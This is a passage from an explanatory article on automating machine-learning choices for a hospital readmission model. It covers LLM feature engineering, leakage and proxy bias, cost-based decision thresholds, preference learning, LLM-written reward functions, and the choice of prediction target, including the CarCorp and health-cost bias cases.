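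Developers of new methods report better results. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) found that language-model methods generally beat OpenFE and AutoGluon on 13 classification datasets. *LLM Genetic Feature Engineering* (2026) reports that LLM-FE outperforms both the older tools and pretrained tabular models. Hao and colleagues' test doesn't settle that claim, because they left their version of LLM-FE out of the main results after it failed to make progress within ten rounds. But their test is more useful to a hospital that already runs AutoGluon and needs to know whether new features will improve on it.

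### Operations chosen by habit

In *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024) studied which operations language models choose when building features. They gave four models a list of 21 operations and had them build one feature at a time from one or two columns, using 27 datasets. For comparison, they ran OpenFE on the same datasets and treated its choices as an approximation of the best ones.

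GPT-4o-mini used multiplication for 32% of its features, and five operations made up 94% of its output. OpenFE's most common operation was grouping the rows and ranking each one within its group. In the hospital, that could mean ranking a patient's creatinine among people with the same diagnosis, which shows whether the result is unusual for that kind of patient. No language model had this operation among its three most common.

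The team then replaced the operations' names with numbers and asked the models to choose at random. The preference for simple operations disappeared, so the operations' positions in the list hadn't caused it. The preference was weaker in the two small models in the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, than in the two larger ones.

The habit coincided with worse predictions, although the study doesn't prove that it caused them. OpenFE's features improved performance on 21 of the 27 datasets, GPT-4o-mini's on 10 and Gemini 1.5 Flash's on 6. Both larger models worsened predictions on average, even though the software had kept only features that improved a validation score. Küken and colleagues acknowledged that the fixed list may have put language models at a disadvantage, because CAAFE lets them write any code they like. But *LLM-FE* found a similar pattern in CAAFE itself, where multiplication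 and division made up as much as 75% of the operations.

Validation scores only help choose among features that have already been proposed, so they can rule out a bad multiplication but can't add a missing ranking. LLM-FE addresses this by searching for longer and encouraging variety, which produced many more grouped averages, minimums and maximums. *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering* (2025) instead scores ten sets of features from FeatLLM and drops the weakest three before combining the rest.

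### Features that pass validation and shouldn't

Validation catches code that fails and many features that add only noise. It can't catch a feature that predicts well for the wrong reason.

One such reason is leakage, where a feature contains information that won't be available when the model makes its prediction. Suppose a patient leaves hospital on 1 March and returns on 15 March. If the software counts that patient's admissions using the whole table, the count includes the return, which the model is supposed to predict. The validation data contain the same mistake, so the feature raises the score, and a tool that keeps whatever raises the score will keep it.

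The usual remedy is a cutoff that excludes every row dated after the prediction. But the date in a record may show when something happened rather than when somebody entered it. If clerks add the final diagnosis two weeks after a patient leaves and file it under the discharge date, it passes the cutoff even though it won't be available when the nurses need their call list. Testing on a later year doesn't help, because the clerks have completed that year's records too. The silent run that Po and colleagues recommended would probably help, since the model would have to work from records that are still incomplete.

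A feature can also stand in for a protected trait such as sex or ethnicity. Hollmann and colleagues showed this with an invented dataset for predicting from a name whether someone was a doctor or a nurse. In the sample rows given to GPT-4, all the doctors had typically male names and all the nurses had female names ending in "a". GPT-4 proposed a feature marking names that end in "a", with a comment that such names might be more common among women and that the professions might have a gender bias.

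Validation gives some protection because it removes features based on stereotypes that don't match the data. But when the data contain the same bias as the language model, the feature predicts well and stays. In this case the comment revealed the problem, but a hospital feature such as the average number of missed appointments in a patient's postcode could track ethnicity without its name or explanation suggesting it. To check, the hospital would have to compare the feature and the prediction model's errors across ethnic groups.

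Memorised datasets cause a different problem, which affects the evidence for these tools more than their use in a hospital. Language models learn from web pages that include public datasets and discussions of which features work on them. Küken and colleagues checked for memorisation by asking each model to complete rows and values from 35 datasets. Eight datasets failed the check with at least one model, and the team excluded them. A remembered feature passes validation because it works on that dataset, but it doesn't show that the tool could find a good feature in private hospital records.

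Hollmann and colleagues included four datasets released after GPT-4's training data ended, and CAAFE improved AUROC on all of them, by between 0.0003 and 0.0102. Memorisation can't easily explain these gains, but they are small. The datasets Hao and colleagues used were also public, so if memorisation affected their results, it probably made language models look better than they were.

### Which data to collect and which features to forbid

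Software can now propose features and select among them, but it works with what people have recorded. If the hospital wants its model to consider whether a patient lives alone, it has to decide to have nurses ask every patient and record the answer, which takes time they could have spent on the telephone. An automated search can't detect that this field is missing, because it compares only the columns it has.

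People can also improve the proposals. CAAFE depends on the user's description of the data, and Hollmann and colleagues expected that more accurate descriptions than the ones they took from the web would produce better features. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* found that adding human preferences to its search raised its average reduction in error over the best competing method from 9.02% to 11.23% when a boosted-tree model made the predictions.

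The hospital also has to decide which features are off limits. It can't leave this to the validation score, because a forbidden feature may well improve predictions. Deleting the ethnicity column isn't enough if the software can rebuild much of the same information from postcode and language, so the rule has to cover the features the software creates too. Hollmann and colleagues advise people not to use CAAFE on data with demographic information, or to double-check every feature it generates. Patient records nearly always contain such information, so a hospital that uses CAAFE needs someone to check each feature before it goes into the model. Checking is manageable for ten rounds of CAAFE, but much harder for the thousands of features that Deep Feature Synthesis can build from a full hospital database.

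## Setting the metric and the decision threshold

Once the hospital has its features, it has to decide what makes one model better than another, and how high a patient's risk must be before a nurse calls. Three quantities matter here, and people often mix them up:

- The **training loss** is the number an algorithm reduces while it fits a model. Logistic regression usually reduces log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A patient who comes back adds 0.7 to the loss if the predicted risk was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%.
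- The **metric** compares finished models. For Po and colleagues it was AUPRC, which none of their algorithms had maximised in training.
- The **decision threshold** turns a score into an action. Changing it changes the call list but leaves the model as it was.

scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide for users of the library, compares a model's score to the chance of rain and the threshold to the decision to take an umbrella. Two people can agree on the forecast and still disagree about the umbrella, because one of them minds getting wet more than the other.

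### What a missed patient costs

Suppose a needless call costs the hospital 50 dollars, and failing to call a patient who then comes back costs 450. Write these costs as $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$, for a false positive and a false negative. If a patient's chance of coming back is $p$, the expected cost of calling is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, because the call is wasted if the patient would have stayed well. The expected cost of not calling is $p\,c_{FN}$. Calling is cheaper when

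$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad p > t = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

With costs of 50 and 450, the threshold $t$ is 50/500, or 0.10. If a missed patient costs 200 instead of 450, the threshold rises to 50/250, or 0.20.

The 450 dollars is the average net saving from calling a patient who would otherwise be readmitted. It is far less than the cost of a readmission because most calls don't prevent one. If a readmission costs 5,000 dollars and a call prevents one in ten, calling such a patient saves 500 dollars on average, minus 50 for the call. If a call prevents only one in twenty, the net saving falls to 200 dollars and the threshold doubles, even though the model and the patients are the same. A hospital that counts only readmissions may struggle to justify either figure, since Du and colleagues found no significant effect of calls on readmissions.

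Here are ten invented patients, with the amount the hospital can expect to save by calling each one. A negative number means the call costs more than it saves.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Saving if a missed patient costs 450 | Saving if a missed patient costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 260 | 105 |
| B | 0.42 | 160 | 55 |
| C | 0.28 | 90 | 20 |
| D | 0.22 | 60 | 5 |
| E | 0.16 | 30 | −10 |
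| F | 0.14 | 20 | −15 |
| G | 0.12 | 10 | −20 |
| H | 0.08 | −10 | −30 |
| I | 0.04 | −30 | −40 |
| J | 0.02 | −40 | −45 |

At 450 the nurses should call seven patients, and at 200 only the first four. Patients E, F and G would no longer get a call, even though their health and scores haven't changed.

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the patients with a score of 0.10 come back. If the model gave everyone half their true risk, only A to D would score above 0.10, and the nurses would miss three patients worth calling. AUROC and AUPRC wouldn't reveal the problem, because they depend only on the order of the patients, which halving every score doesn't change. A team that chooses its model by either metric therefore needs to check calibration separately.

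The formula also works only if the hospital has enough nurses. If they have time for only three calls, they should call A, B and C whatever the threshold. The hospital can still use the costs to estimate how much the shortage loses it. At 450 dollars per missed patient, not calling D, E, F and G gives up an expected saving of 120 dollars, which a manager can compare with the price of extra nursing time.

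### Letting software find the cutoff

By default, scikit-learn assigns a case to the positive class when its predicted probability is above 0.5. If each missed patient costs the hospital $450, applying this threshold to the list above would mean calling only patient A and giving up $370 of the $630 the hospital could save. The guide warns that the default is unsuitable for most uses, and gives the example of doctors looking for tumours, who would accept extra tests to avoid missing a cancer.

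Since version 1.5, the library has included a tool that searches for a better cutoff, which scikit-learn's *TunedThresholdClassifierCV* documents. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. It scores the records by five-fold cross-validation, with about the same share of readmitted patients in each part.
2. It tries 100 thresholds on those scores and calculates a metric for each.
3. It keeps the threshold with the best average result and refits the model on all the records.

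The metric in step 2 is balanced accuracy unless the user chooses another. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of readmitted patients who get a call and the share of other patients who don't. If a fraction $\pi$ of the $n$ patients are readmitted, calling one more patient with risk $p$ raises the first share by $p/(n\pi)$ on average and lowers the second by $(1-p)/(n(1-\pi))$. The call improves the metric when $p$ is greater than $\pi$, so the best threshold is the readmission rate.

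Another common metric, F1, combines precision (the share of calls that reach a returning patient) with recall (the share of returning patients who get a call):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of returning patients called, $FP$ the number of needless calls and $FN$ the number of returning patients missed. The denominator of F1 is the number of calls plus the number of returning patients. One more call adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the best F1 the model can reach.

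Choosing either metric also sets a cost for missing a patient. The table shows that cost for the ten patients, assuming that their predicted risks are correct and that a needless call costs 50.

| Basis for the threshold | Threshold | Patients called | Implied cost of a missed patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy, or the 0.5 default | 0.50 | A | 50 |
| F1 | 0.26 | A to C | About 140 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.21 | A to D | About 190 |
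| Stated costs of 50 and 200 | 0.20 | A to D | 200 |
| Stated costs of 50 and 450 | 0.10 | A to G | 450 |

Balanced accuracy happens to suit a hospital where a missed patient costs 200, but the cost it implies depends on how common readmissions are. If the readmission rate fell to 10%, the implied cost of a missed patient would rise to 450, although missing one would do no more harm than before. With F1, the implied cost depends on how good the model is. A better model has a higher F1 and therefore a higher threshold, which lowers the implied cost of a missed patient. With a nearly perfect model, the threshold approaches 0.5 and both kinds of mistake count almost equally.

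The hospital can fix this by giving the tool its own costs as the metric. In the guide's insurance company example, this moved the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.02. If those scores were calibrated, a cutoff of 0.02 would imply that a missed case costs 49 times as much as a false alarm. A hospital that knows its costs and trusts the model's probabilities can skip the search and enter 0.10 directly. Tuning is more useful when the scores are badly calibrated, because it looks for the cutoff that works best on the scores as they are.

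AutoML tools can also set the threshold. AutoGluon can tune it to the user's metric, and H2O uses the cutoff with the highest F1 by default. A hospital that accepts H2O's default yes-or-no predictions therefore also accepts the weight F1 gives to a missed patient.

Two mistakes are easy to make with these tools. One is to tune the threshold on the data used to train the model, where the scores look more certain than they will for new patients. The other is to leave the wrong outcome set as the positive class. If the hospital's records use 0 for "readmitted" and 1 for "not readmitted", a tool that maximises F1 for label 1 will be optimised to find people who don't need a call.

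### Several objectives at once

Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022), in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, point out that people might put up with disliking 40% of the music a system recommends, while a 20% false-positive rate would be terrible in a system that recommends criminal convictions. A single number is often not enough to express such judgements, so a team may want to track two or more.

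Suppose the hospital wants a high AUPRC and also wants the model to find returning patients equally well in two ethnic groups. It has four candidates:

| Model | AUPRC | Gap in recall between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 12 points |
| 2 | 0.58 | 4 points |
| 3 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 4 | 0.55 | 3 points |

Model 2 is better than Model 3 on both objectives, so there is no reason to choose Model 3. The other three form a Pareto front, the set of models that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. A multi-objective search returns the whole front, and the user chooses from it. Most people would probably give up 0.01 of AUPRC to cut the gap from 12 points to 4, but the search can't establish that this is a good trade.

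The hospital could instead set a fairness constraint, such as having the software find the model with the highest AUPRC among those with a gap of no more than five points. The software would then return Model 2. This is easy to automate once somebody has chosen which gap to measure and how large it can be. That choice is difficult because, as Khuat and colleagues note, there are many technical definitions of fairness and some contradict each other.

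If 30 of 100 patients return in one group and 10 of 100 in another, a perfect model would flag exactly those 40 people for a call. Recall would be equal in both groups, but nurses would call 30% of one group and 10% of the other. If the hospital insists on equal call rates with the same 40 calls, the nurses have to call 20 people in each group. They then miss ten patients who needed help and make ten needless calls, so even perfect predictions can't satisfy both definitions.

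### Learning what the user wants from pairs of options

People who can't put a dollar figure on a missed patient may still be able to say which of two call lists they prefer. Suppose a nurse manager prefers the list of seven patients above to the list of four. The three extra calls, to E, F and G, would reach 0.42 returning patients on average and waste 2.58 calls. Her choice makes sense only if missing a patient is worse than making about six needless calls (2.58 divided by 0.42), which cost roughly 300 dollars. Further choices between lists would narrow the range of dollar values consistent with her preferences.

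Software that learns preferences does this with more objectives and more options. *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on neural networks that could be more accurate or use less energy. Each setting of the hyperparameters produced a Pareto front, because stopping the training earlier saved energy but lost some accuracy. To compare settings, a search has to score entire fronts, and experts have several formulas for doing so. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible results a front covers, and maximum spread measures how wide a range of options it offers. An ordinary user might have a clear idea of a good front without knowing which formula matches it.

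The method shows the user pairs of fronts and asks which is better. It describes each front $P$ as a list of numbers $f_P$ and looks for weights $w$ such that

$$w \cdot (f_{P_1} - f_{P_2}) > 0 \quad \text{whenever the user preferred } P_1 \text{ to } P_2$$

The score is the weighted sum $w \cdot f_P$, and SMAC, the search method behind Auto-WEKA, looks for the hyperparameters that maximise it.

In the main experiment, the software learned from 28 such choices and then tuned networks on 32 datasets. When the user wanted maximum spread, tuning with the learned score gave a spread of 0.61. Optimising spread directly gave 0.65, and optimising a formula for even spacing, which a user might have picked by mistake, gave 0.19. The learned score did at least as well as the chosen formula in 11 of the 16 combinations of true preference and formula.

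However, the users were simulated by a program that answered each question by applying one of the formulas, so its answers were always consistent. The experiment shows that software can recover a consistent preference from a few dozen answers, but not that a hospital manager has one. The researchers had also chosen accuracy and energy as the objectives in advance, and they limited the method to two objectives because people may find it hard to compare fronts with more.

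Giovanelli and colleagues describe an earlier system by Kulbach, Philipp and Thoma (2020) that applied preference learning to the loss function. It learned how to weight several standard loss functions from a user's choices between sets of predictions. It could only combine existing losses, so a user couldn't have expressed a preference for something none of them measured.

### Rewards written by language models

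Reinforcement learning has gone furthest in automating the objective. In this method, a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward, a number calculated from what it does. For a robot hand turning an object, the reward might add points for getting close to the target angle and for keeping the fingertips near the object, and subtract points for spinning it too fast. Someone has to choose these terms and their weights, and a poor choice can teach the robot the wrong behaviour.

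Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this job to GPT-4. The language model received the code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task, and wrote 16 candidate reward functions. The software trained a robot with each, scored the robots, and gave GPT-4 the best reward together with a record of how its separate terms had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 more, for five rounds in all. This amounts to one search inside another:

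$$R^* = \underset{R}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; F\big(\mathcal{A}(R)\big)$$

The inner step $\mathcal{A}(R)$ trains a robot to maximise the reward $R$. The outer step compares the trained robots using a fitness function $F$, such as the distance run or the share of attempts that succeed. GPT-4's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks. But the benchmarks' designers had supplied $F$, so GPT-4 did not decide what counted as success.

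A search for a training loss can have the same structure, with a validation metric in place of $F$. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) has language models rewrite the whole update rule rather than only the loss. The update rule is the calculation that turns a program's experience into changes in its behaviour. The network's architecture and the rest of the training set-up stay fixed.

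Newer reward-writing systems mostly improve the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidates as a tree and prompts the language model for a reward with a higher task score. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, starts from a specification that already includes the metrics and constraints. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model in separate roles, some for proposing unusual rewards and others for making cautious repairs, and keeps the best five rewards found so far.

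Chang and colleagues report the highest average result on all 14 tasks they tested. For six of these tasks, they also report a score where 1 means performance equal to that of the human-written reward. Their average was 2.49, against 1.46 for Eureka, but opening a cabinet accounts for more than half of their six-task total, and their median was about 1.3. Like Eureka, their method selected rewards using a task metric or success rate that people had supplied.

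### Removing the supplied metric

Some goals have no obvious fitness function. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, wanted a program that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship" in a driving game. They gave that sentence to a language model and ran four rounds of the following process:

1. The language model wrote ten reward functions, and a filter kept five.
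2. The software trained a driver with each.
3. A model that can interpret video as well as text compared every pair of drivers, and the software picked the best driver from its answers.
4. One of the researchers watched that driver and wrote comments, which the language model used in the next round.

The researchers repeated the whole experiment ten times and compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman driver trained on a reward that experts had refined over a long period. A driver counted as valid if it spent no more time hitting other cars or driving off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers.

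| Version | Valid drivers | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full process | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full process, with a language model's comments instead of a person's | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The automatic judge was surprisingly good at comparing drivers, agreeing with human judges 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 79% of the time. Yet replacing one person's comments in each round cut the number of valid drivers from ten to three. With only ten repetitions the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. Even if a judge picks the best of five drivers, that driver may still drive badly, and someone has to notice when all five are cutting corners.

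Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, had a language model write the metric too, with no person in the loop. In their system, LEARN-Opt, the model uses a description of the robot and its task to propose a measure of success, then turns it into code. The system repeats this to build three independent evaluators, which vote on the best reward.

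The best of ten LEARN-Opt runs matched or beat Eureka's best on most of the five tasks, but the average run did worse than the original human-written reward on all five. On a task where a four-legged robot has to run forward, the original reward produced an average speed of 7.04, while rewards from LEARN-Opt averaged 5.30 on new random seeds. When the researchers gave LEARN-Opt their own metric, forward speed, the average rose to 7.01. Choosing the best of ten runs also requires a metric. The researchers used metrics they had defined themselves, both to make that choice and to check how many judges the system should have.

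### Where the last criterion comes from

These systems have automated only part of setting the objective. A language model can turn a sentence about good sportsmanship into a formula, which people used to do by hand, and its formula sometimes works better than theirs. But a search also needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. The criterion for judging the formula came from a benchmark's metric in Eureka, from a sentence and a researcher's comments in the driving experiment, and from a written task in LEARN-Opt. That task, "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible", already contains most of the metric.

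One could object that this standard is too strict, because people don't invent their criteria from nothing either. An American hospital may count readmissions because Medicare penalises them, and a nurse manager works from goals the hospital has set. If a person who turns those goals into a call list has made a real decision, so has software that does the same. This is a fair point about the formula, so the person who wrote the sentence may have decided less than they think, especially if the sentence was vague and left more of the decision to the language model.

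If the hospital tells a language model to "help patients stay well at home" and lets it write the cost function, the model has to choose a figure for a missed patient. The hospital's records might help to estimate how many returns a call prevents, but they can't determine how much a frightening week at home should count if it doesn't end in a readmission. Figures of 200 and 450 would both look reasonable in the code, but whether E, F and G get a call depends on which one the model chooses. Khuat and colleagues expected problem formulation to be the last part of machine learning to need people, and thought that even this need would eventually weaken. For now, a hospital that wants to make this decision itself has to find the figure in the code and change it if it disagrees.

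## Choosing what to predict

The hospital's costs and thresholds all depend on what its model predicts. So far the target has been readmission within 30 days, but it could be emergency visits, deaths or patients running out of medicine. Developers had automated the choice of algorithm by 2012 and much of the feature building by 2015. They left the choice of target to people for longer, partly because it can't be automated with the methods used for the other decisions.

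A team can use AUPRC to compare two models of 30-day readmission because both predict the same outcome, but scores for different targets aren't comparable. Software that treated the target as another hyperparameter and kept the one with the best score would select whichever target is easiest to predict. The Taiwanese model scored higher when planned stays were included, so such a search would include them, and nurses would spend their time calling patients who already have appointments.

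According to Karmaker and colleagues, a data scientist and a domain expert, such as a doctor, usually choose what to predict by discussing several possible tasks and checking whether the data exist for each. The researchers suggested that their field had been reluctant to automate this work because it involves so much human interaction and because judging the result is largely subjective.

### How a company settled on a credit score

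Passi and Barocas followed one of these discussions at an American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. The trade calls these people leads. CarCorp's project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Over the course of the project, the meaning of quality changed four times:

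1. **Quality became the ability to get finance.** Some staff thought a good lead was someone with a good salary, and others thought it was someone whose preferred car the dealer had in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they decided to predict whether a dealer could finance the person.
2. **The ability to get finance became a dealer's decision.** Dealers had different rules, so the task was now to match each lead with the dealer most likely to approve it. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told the company whom they had approved.
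3. **The dealer's decision became a credit score.** Analysts knew that dealers relied on credit scores, and the company had approximate scores for about a tenth of its leads. The team would try to predict the rest.
4. **The score became a yes or no.** CarCorp's suppliers gave scores as ranges that overlapped, such as 451–500 and 476–525. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that people above 500 were much more likely to get finance, so the team sorted everyone into two classes, above and below 500.

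The range from 476 to 525 contained people from both classes, and the best models could separate them only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

Each of these steps was reasonable, but together they changed who would get an offer. With the matching task, someone with a score of 480 could still reach a dealer who had approved similar people, but with the cutoff at 500, no dealer would see that person's details. However, matching would repeat any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while the cutoff might introduce dealers to people they had previously ignored. Passi and Barocas thought it far from obvious which concern was more serious.

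By the end, the last definition had largely replaced the original goal. When a business analyst explained why the project had failed, he talked about how hard it was to tell one kind of bad credit from another and didn't return to the question of what makes a good lead.

Software that chooses a target from existing columns would probably have settled on the credit score faster, since the column for dealers' decisions was nearly empty. The data scientists also advised CarCorp to start collecting those decisions, which such software would not have suggested.

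### Health costs in place of health needs

The CarCorp project stopped because its target was too hard to predict. A target that is easy to predict can do more harm, because the model works well enough for people to use.

Health systems in the United States use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used example. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness. But because access to care is unequal, the country spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that, among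 patients classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This assumes the gap closes completely, so a hospital that replaced cost with another imperfect target would probably see a smaller change.

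A more accurate model of cost wouldn't have solved the problem. Suppose two patients have the same five chronic illnesses. One costs $12,000 a year, and the other costs $8,000 because she has no clinic nearby and sees a doctor less often. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the second patient lower. Checking that the model is equally accurate for Black and white patients wouldn't help either, because it already predicted cost equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*.

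The target also affects which features look useful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to this case to study how the choice of risk factors affects which patients are selected. If patients who live far from a clinic have lower costs, distance will improve a prediction of cost. An automated search will therefore keep distance as a feature, and these patients will move further down the list.

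Researchers have tried to develop tests for targets. One is predictive validity, which *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes as checking whether a proposed target predicts other related outcomes. Health care cost, used as a target in place of need, would probably pass this test because sick people tend to cost more. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have approved cost for this reason, even though cost is a poor substitute for need when access to care is unequal. The 2023 paper still listed protocols for assessing a target's validity as future work.

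Software can help choose a target once people have named the alternatives. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a measure called AEquity on equal numbers of Black and white patients, 1,024 in total. The study compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as targets, and reports that even this small sample was enough to identify the least biased. But if people had only considered different kinds of cost, AEquity couldn't have added chronic conditions to the list.

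*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question for hospitals that predict readmissions about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The Taiwanese hospital counted only readmissions to its own wards. A patient who lives an hour away and goes to a nearer hospital when she gets worse would count as having stayed well. If patients from distant villages do this often, the model will underestimate their need for calls, and the test data will contain the same mistake.

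### Describing a task so that software can build it

Software needs a precise way to describe a prediction target before it can propose one. *Label, Segment, Featurize* (Kanter, Gillespie and Veeramachaneni, 2016) provided a three-stage scheme for turning raw records into a training table. According to MIT News, the first stage labels the important data points, the second determines which stretches of time are relevant, and the third builds features with Deep Feature Synthesis.

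For the hospital, a task in this style has four parts:

- The **cutoff time** is when the model makes its prediction. Features can use only records from before then.
- The **lead time** is the gap between the prediction and the period it is about.
- The **prediction window** is the length of that period.
- The **labelling function** is a short piece of code that looks at the records in the window and returns the outcome, such as 1 if there was an unplanned admission and 0 if there wasn't.

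In a tutorial on predicting which customers will leave, Alteryx, a software company, uses a lead time of one month and a window of one month. A customer who leaves in January therefore gives the label for a prediction made at the start of December. The same idea can be written as a formula, where $y_i$ is the label for patient $i$:

$$y_i = g\left(\{\, r \in R_i : c_i + \ell < t_r \le c_i + \ell + w \,\}\right)$$

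- $R_i$ is the set of the patient's records, and $t_r$ is the date of record $r$.
- $c_i$ is the cutoff time, $\ell$ is the lead time and $w$ is the length of the window.
- $g$ is the labelling function.

Take an invented patient who goes home on 1 March. She visits the emergency department the next day and goes home again. On 15 March she returns for a planned treatment, and on 4 April she has an unplanned admission. Her label depends on the task:

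| Event | Window | Lead time | Days after discharge that count | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit | 7 days | None | 1 to 7 | 1 |
| Emergency visit | 7 days | 2 days | 3 to 9 | 0 |
| Any readmission | 30 days | None | 1 to 30 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 30 days | None | 1 to 30 | 0 |
| Unplanned readmission | 30 days | 7 days | 8 to 37 | 1 |

The lead time is easy to overlook. If nurses call patients 48 hours after discharge, they can't prevent a visit that happened the day before. A model with no lead time would learn to find patients who return too soon for a call to help, so a two-day lead time suits the nurses better.

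Kanter and colleagues applied their scheme to problems in two domains and implemented it for five prediction problems. A data scientist still had to choose the task, but the scheme saved work after that.

### Listing tasks and ranking them

Once a task has separate parts, software can list every combination. Suppose the hospital allows three events (any readmission, an unplanned readmission or an emergency visit), four windows (7, 14, 30 or 90 days) and three lead times (none, 2 or 7 days). That makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 tasks, and a short program could produce the labels for all of them.

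Schreck's MIT master's thesis, *Towards An Automatic Predictive Question Formulation* (2016), did this on a much larger scale. It introduced Trane, a formal language for prediction tasks. Trane could express all 54 prediction problems that Schreck took from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. He then wrote software that used a simpler version of the language, in which a task applies up to five operations to a single column. From a set of Walmart sales records, the software generated 1,077 tasks. Allowing two columns per task would have produced hundreds of thousands.

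Schreck trained models for many of these tasks and looked at a sample of the results. The table gives each task's lowest AUROC across the settings he tried.

| Generated task | Lowest AUROC | Schreck's view |
|---|---|---|
| Will the last store number recorded for this store and department equal X? | Below 0.55 | Meaningless, because a store's number never changes |
| Will every store number recorded for this store differ from X? | Above 0.95 | Similar to the first task |
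| Will the last consumer price index recorded for this store be above X? | 0.55 to 0.65 | Meaningful but very hard |
| Will all weekly sales for this store and department be below X? | 0.65 to 0.95 | Simple and somewhat meaningful |

The two tasks about store numbers are equally useless, but one has almost the worst possible score and the other almost the best, so accuracy can't be used to separate useful tasks from useless ones. Schreck's intuition was that meaningful problems are hard but not impossible. This rule could help remove trivial tasks, but a manager can't use it to decide which of two moderately hard tasks is worth her time.

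Schreck therefore asked volunteers to rate the generated tasks. They gave 157 ratings to 84 tasks, and he used these to train Pernican, a recommendation system similar to those that suggest films. Pernican used a table with a row for each of seven datasets and a column for each of 6,105 kinds of task, and tried to predict the missing ratings. The volunteers had filled at most 84 of the 42,735 cells, or about one in 500.

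Tasks from different datasets also had to share columns in this table, so Schreck sorted the words in the datasets' column names into 15 groups by meaning. One group included "health", "schools", "teachers" and "mothers", so a task about a patient's health and one about a school's teachers could count as the same kind of task.

Pernican did fairly well given so little data. It ranked simple tasks highly and most of the convoluted ones near the bottom. When Schreck withheld all the Walmart ratings, Pernican's fifth-ranked task for that dataset was predicting whether weekly sales would exceed some level, which is close to the task the competition's organisers had set. But its top ten for a Czech bank included predicting whether a customer's date of birth would fall before a certain date. Schreck also compared Pernican's ranking of 55 Walmart tasks with the AUROC for each and found no visible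 relationship, though he noted that the sample was too small to be sure.

Ranking the hospital's 36 tasks would be just as difficult for software that has only the hospital's tables, because the most relevant evidence is about what telephone calls achieve, and that isn't in the patient records. In Du and colleagues' trial, calls reduced emergency visits but had no significant effect on readmissions. This gives a hospital a good reason to predict emergency visits, even if its model of readmissions has a higher AUROC.

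Listing tasks still has an advantage, because software can try many of them before a company commits to one. *Prediction Factory* (2018) points out that companies usually choose a problem before they know how accurate the model will be or whether their data can solve it. CarCorp spent months finding out that it couldn't predict whether a score would be above or below 500. Trying many tasks at once could have shown this early, while the team still had time to collect better data or choose another target.

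### Recommending tasks through dialogue

A system could learn what a user values by asking. *MLFriend* (2019) generates prediction tasks from records of events over time and then recommends them interactively. Karmaker and colleagues set out a fuller design for the top level of their automation scale. In the hospital, it might work like this:

1. **State the goal.** A doctor describes in ordinary words what she wants to achieve. The system asks questions until it knows the event, the window and the lead time, or at least a range for each.
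2. **Write the candidates.** The system writes each task in a formal language and translates it into a sentence that the doctor can understand. "Entity: patient; filter: unplanned; aggregator: count" would become "For each patient, predict the number of unplanned admissions in the next 30 days."
3. **Remove the bad ones.** It drops tasks that make no sense or have too few past cases. In the researchers' flight data, a grammatically correct task was to predict how many of an airline's flights would arrive before they departed.
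4. **Train models.** An AutoML tool builds models for the most promising tasks and measures their accuracy and the time they take.
5. **Recommend and revise.** The doctor sees a short list and marks each task as useful or not. The system updates its ranking and tries again.

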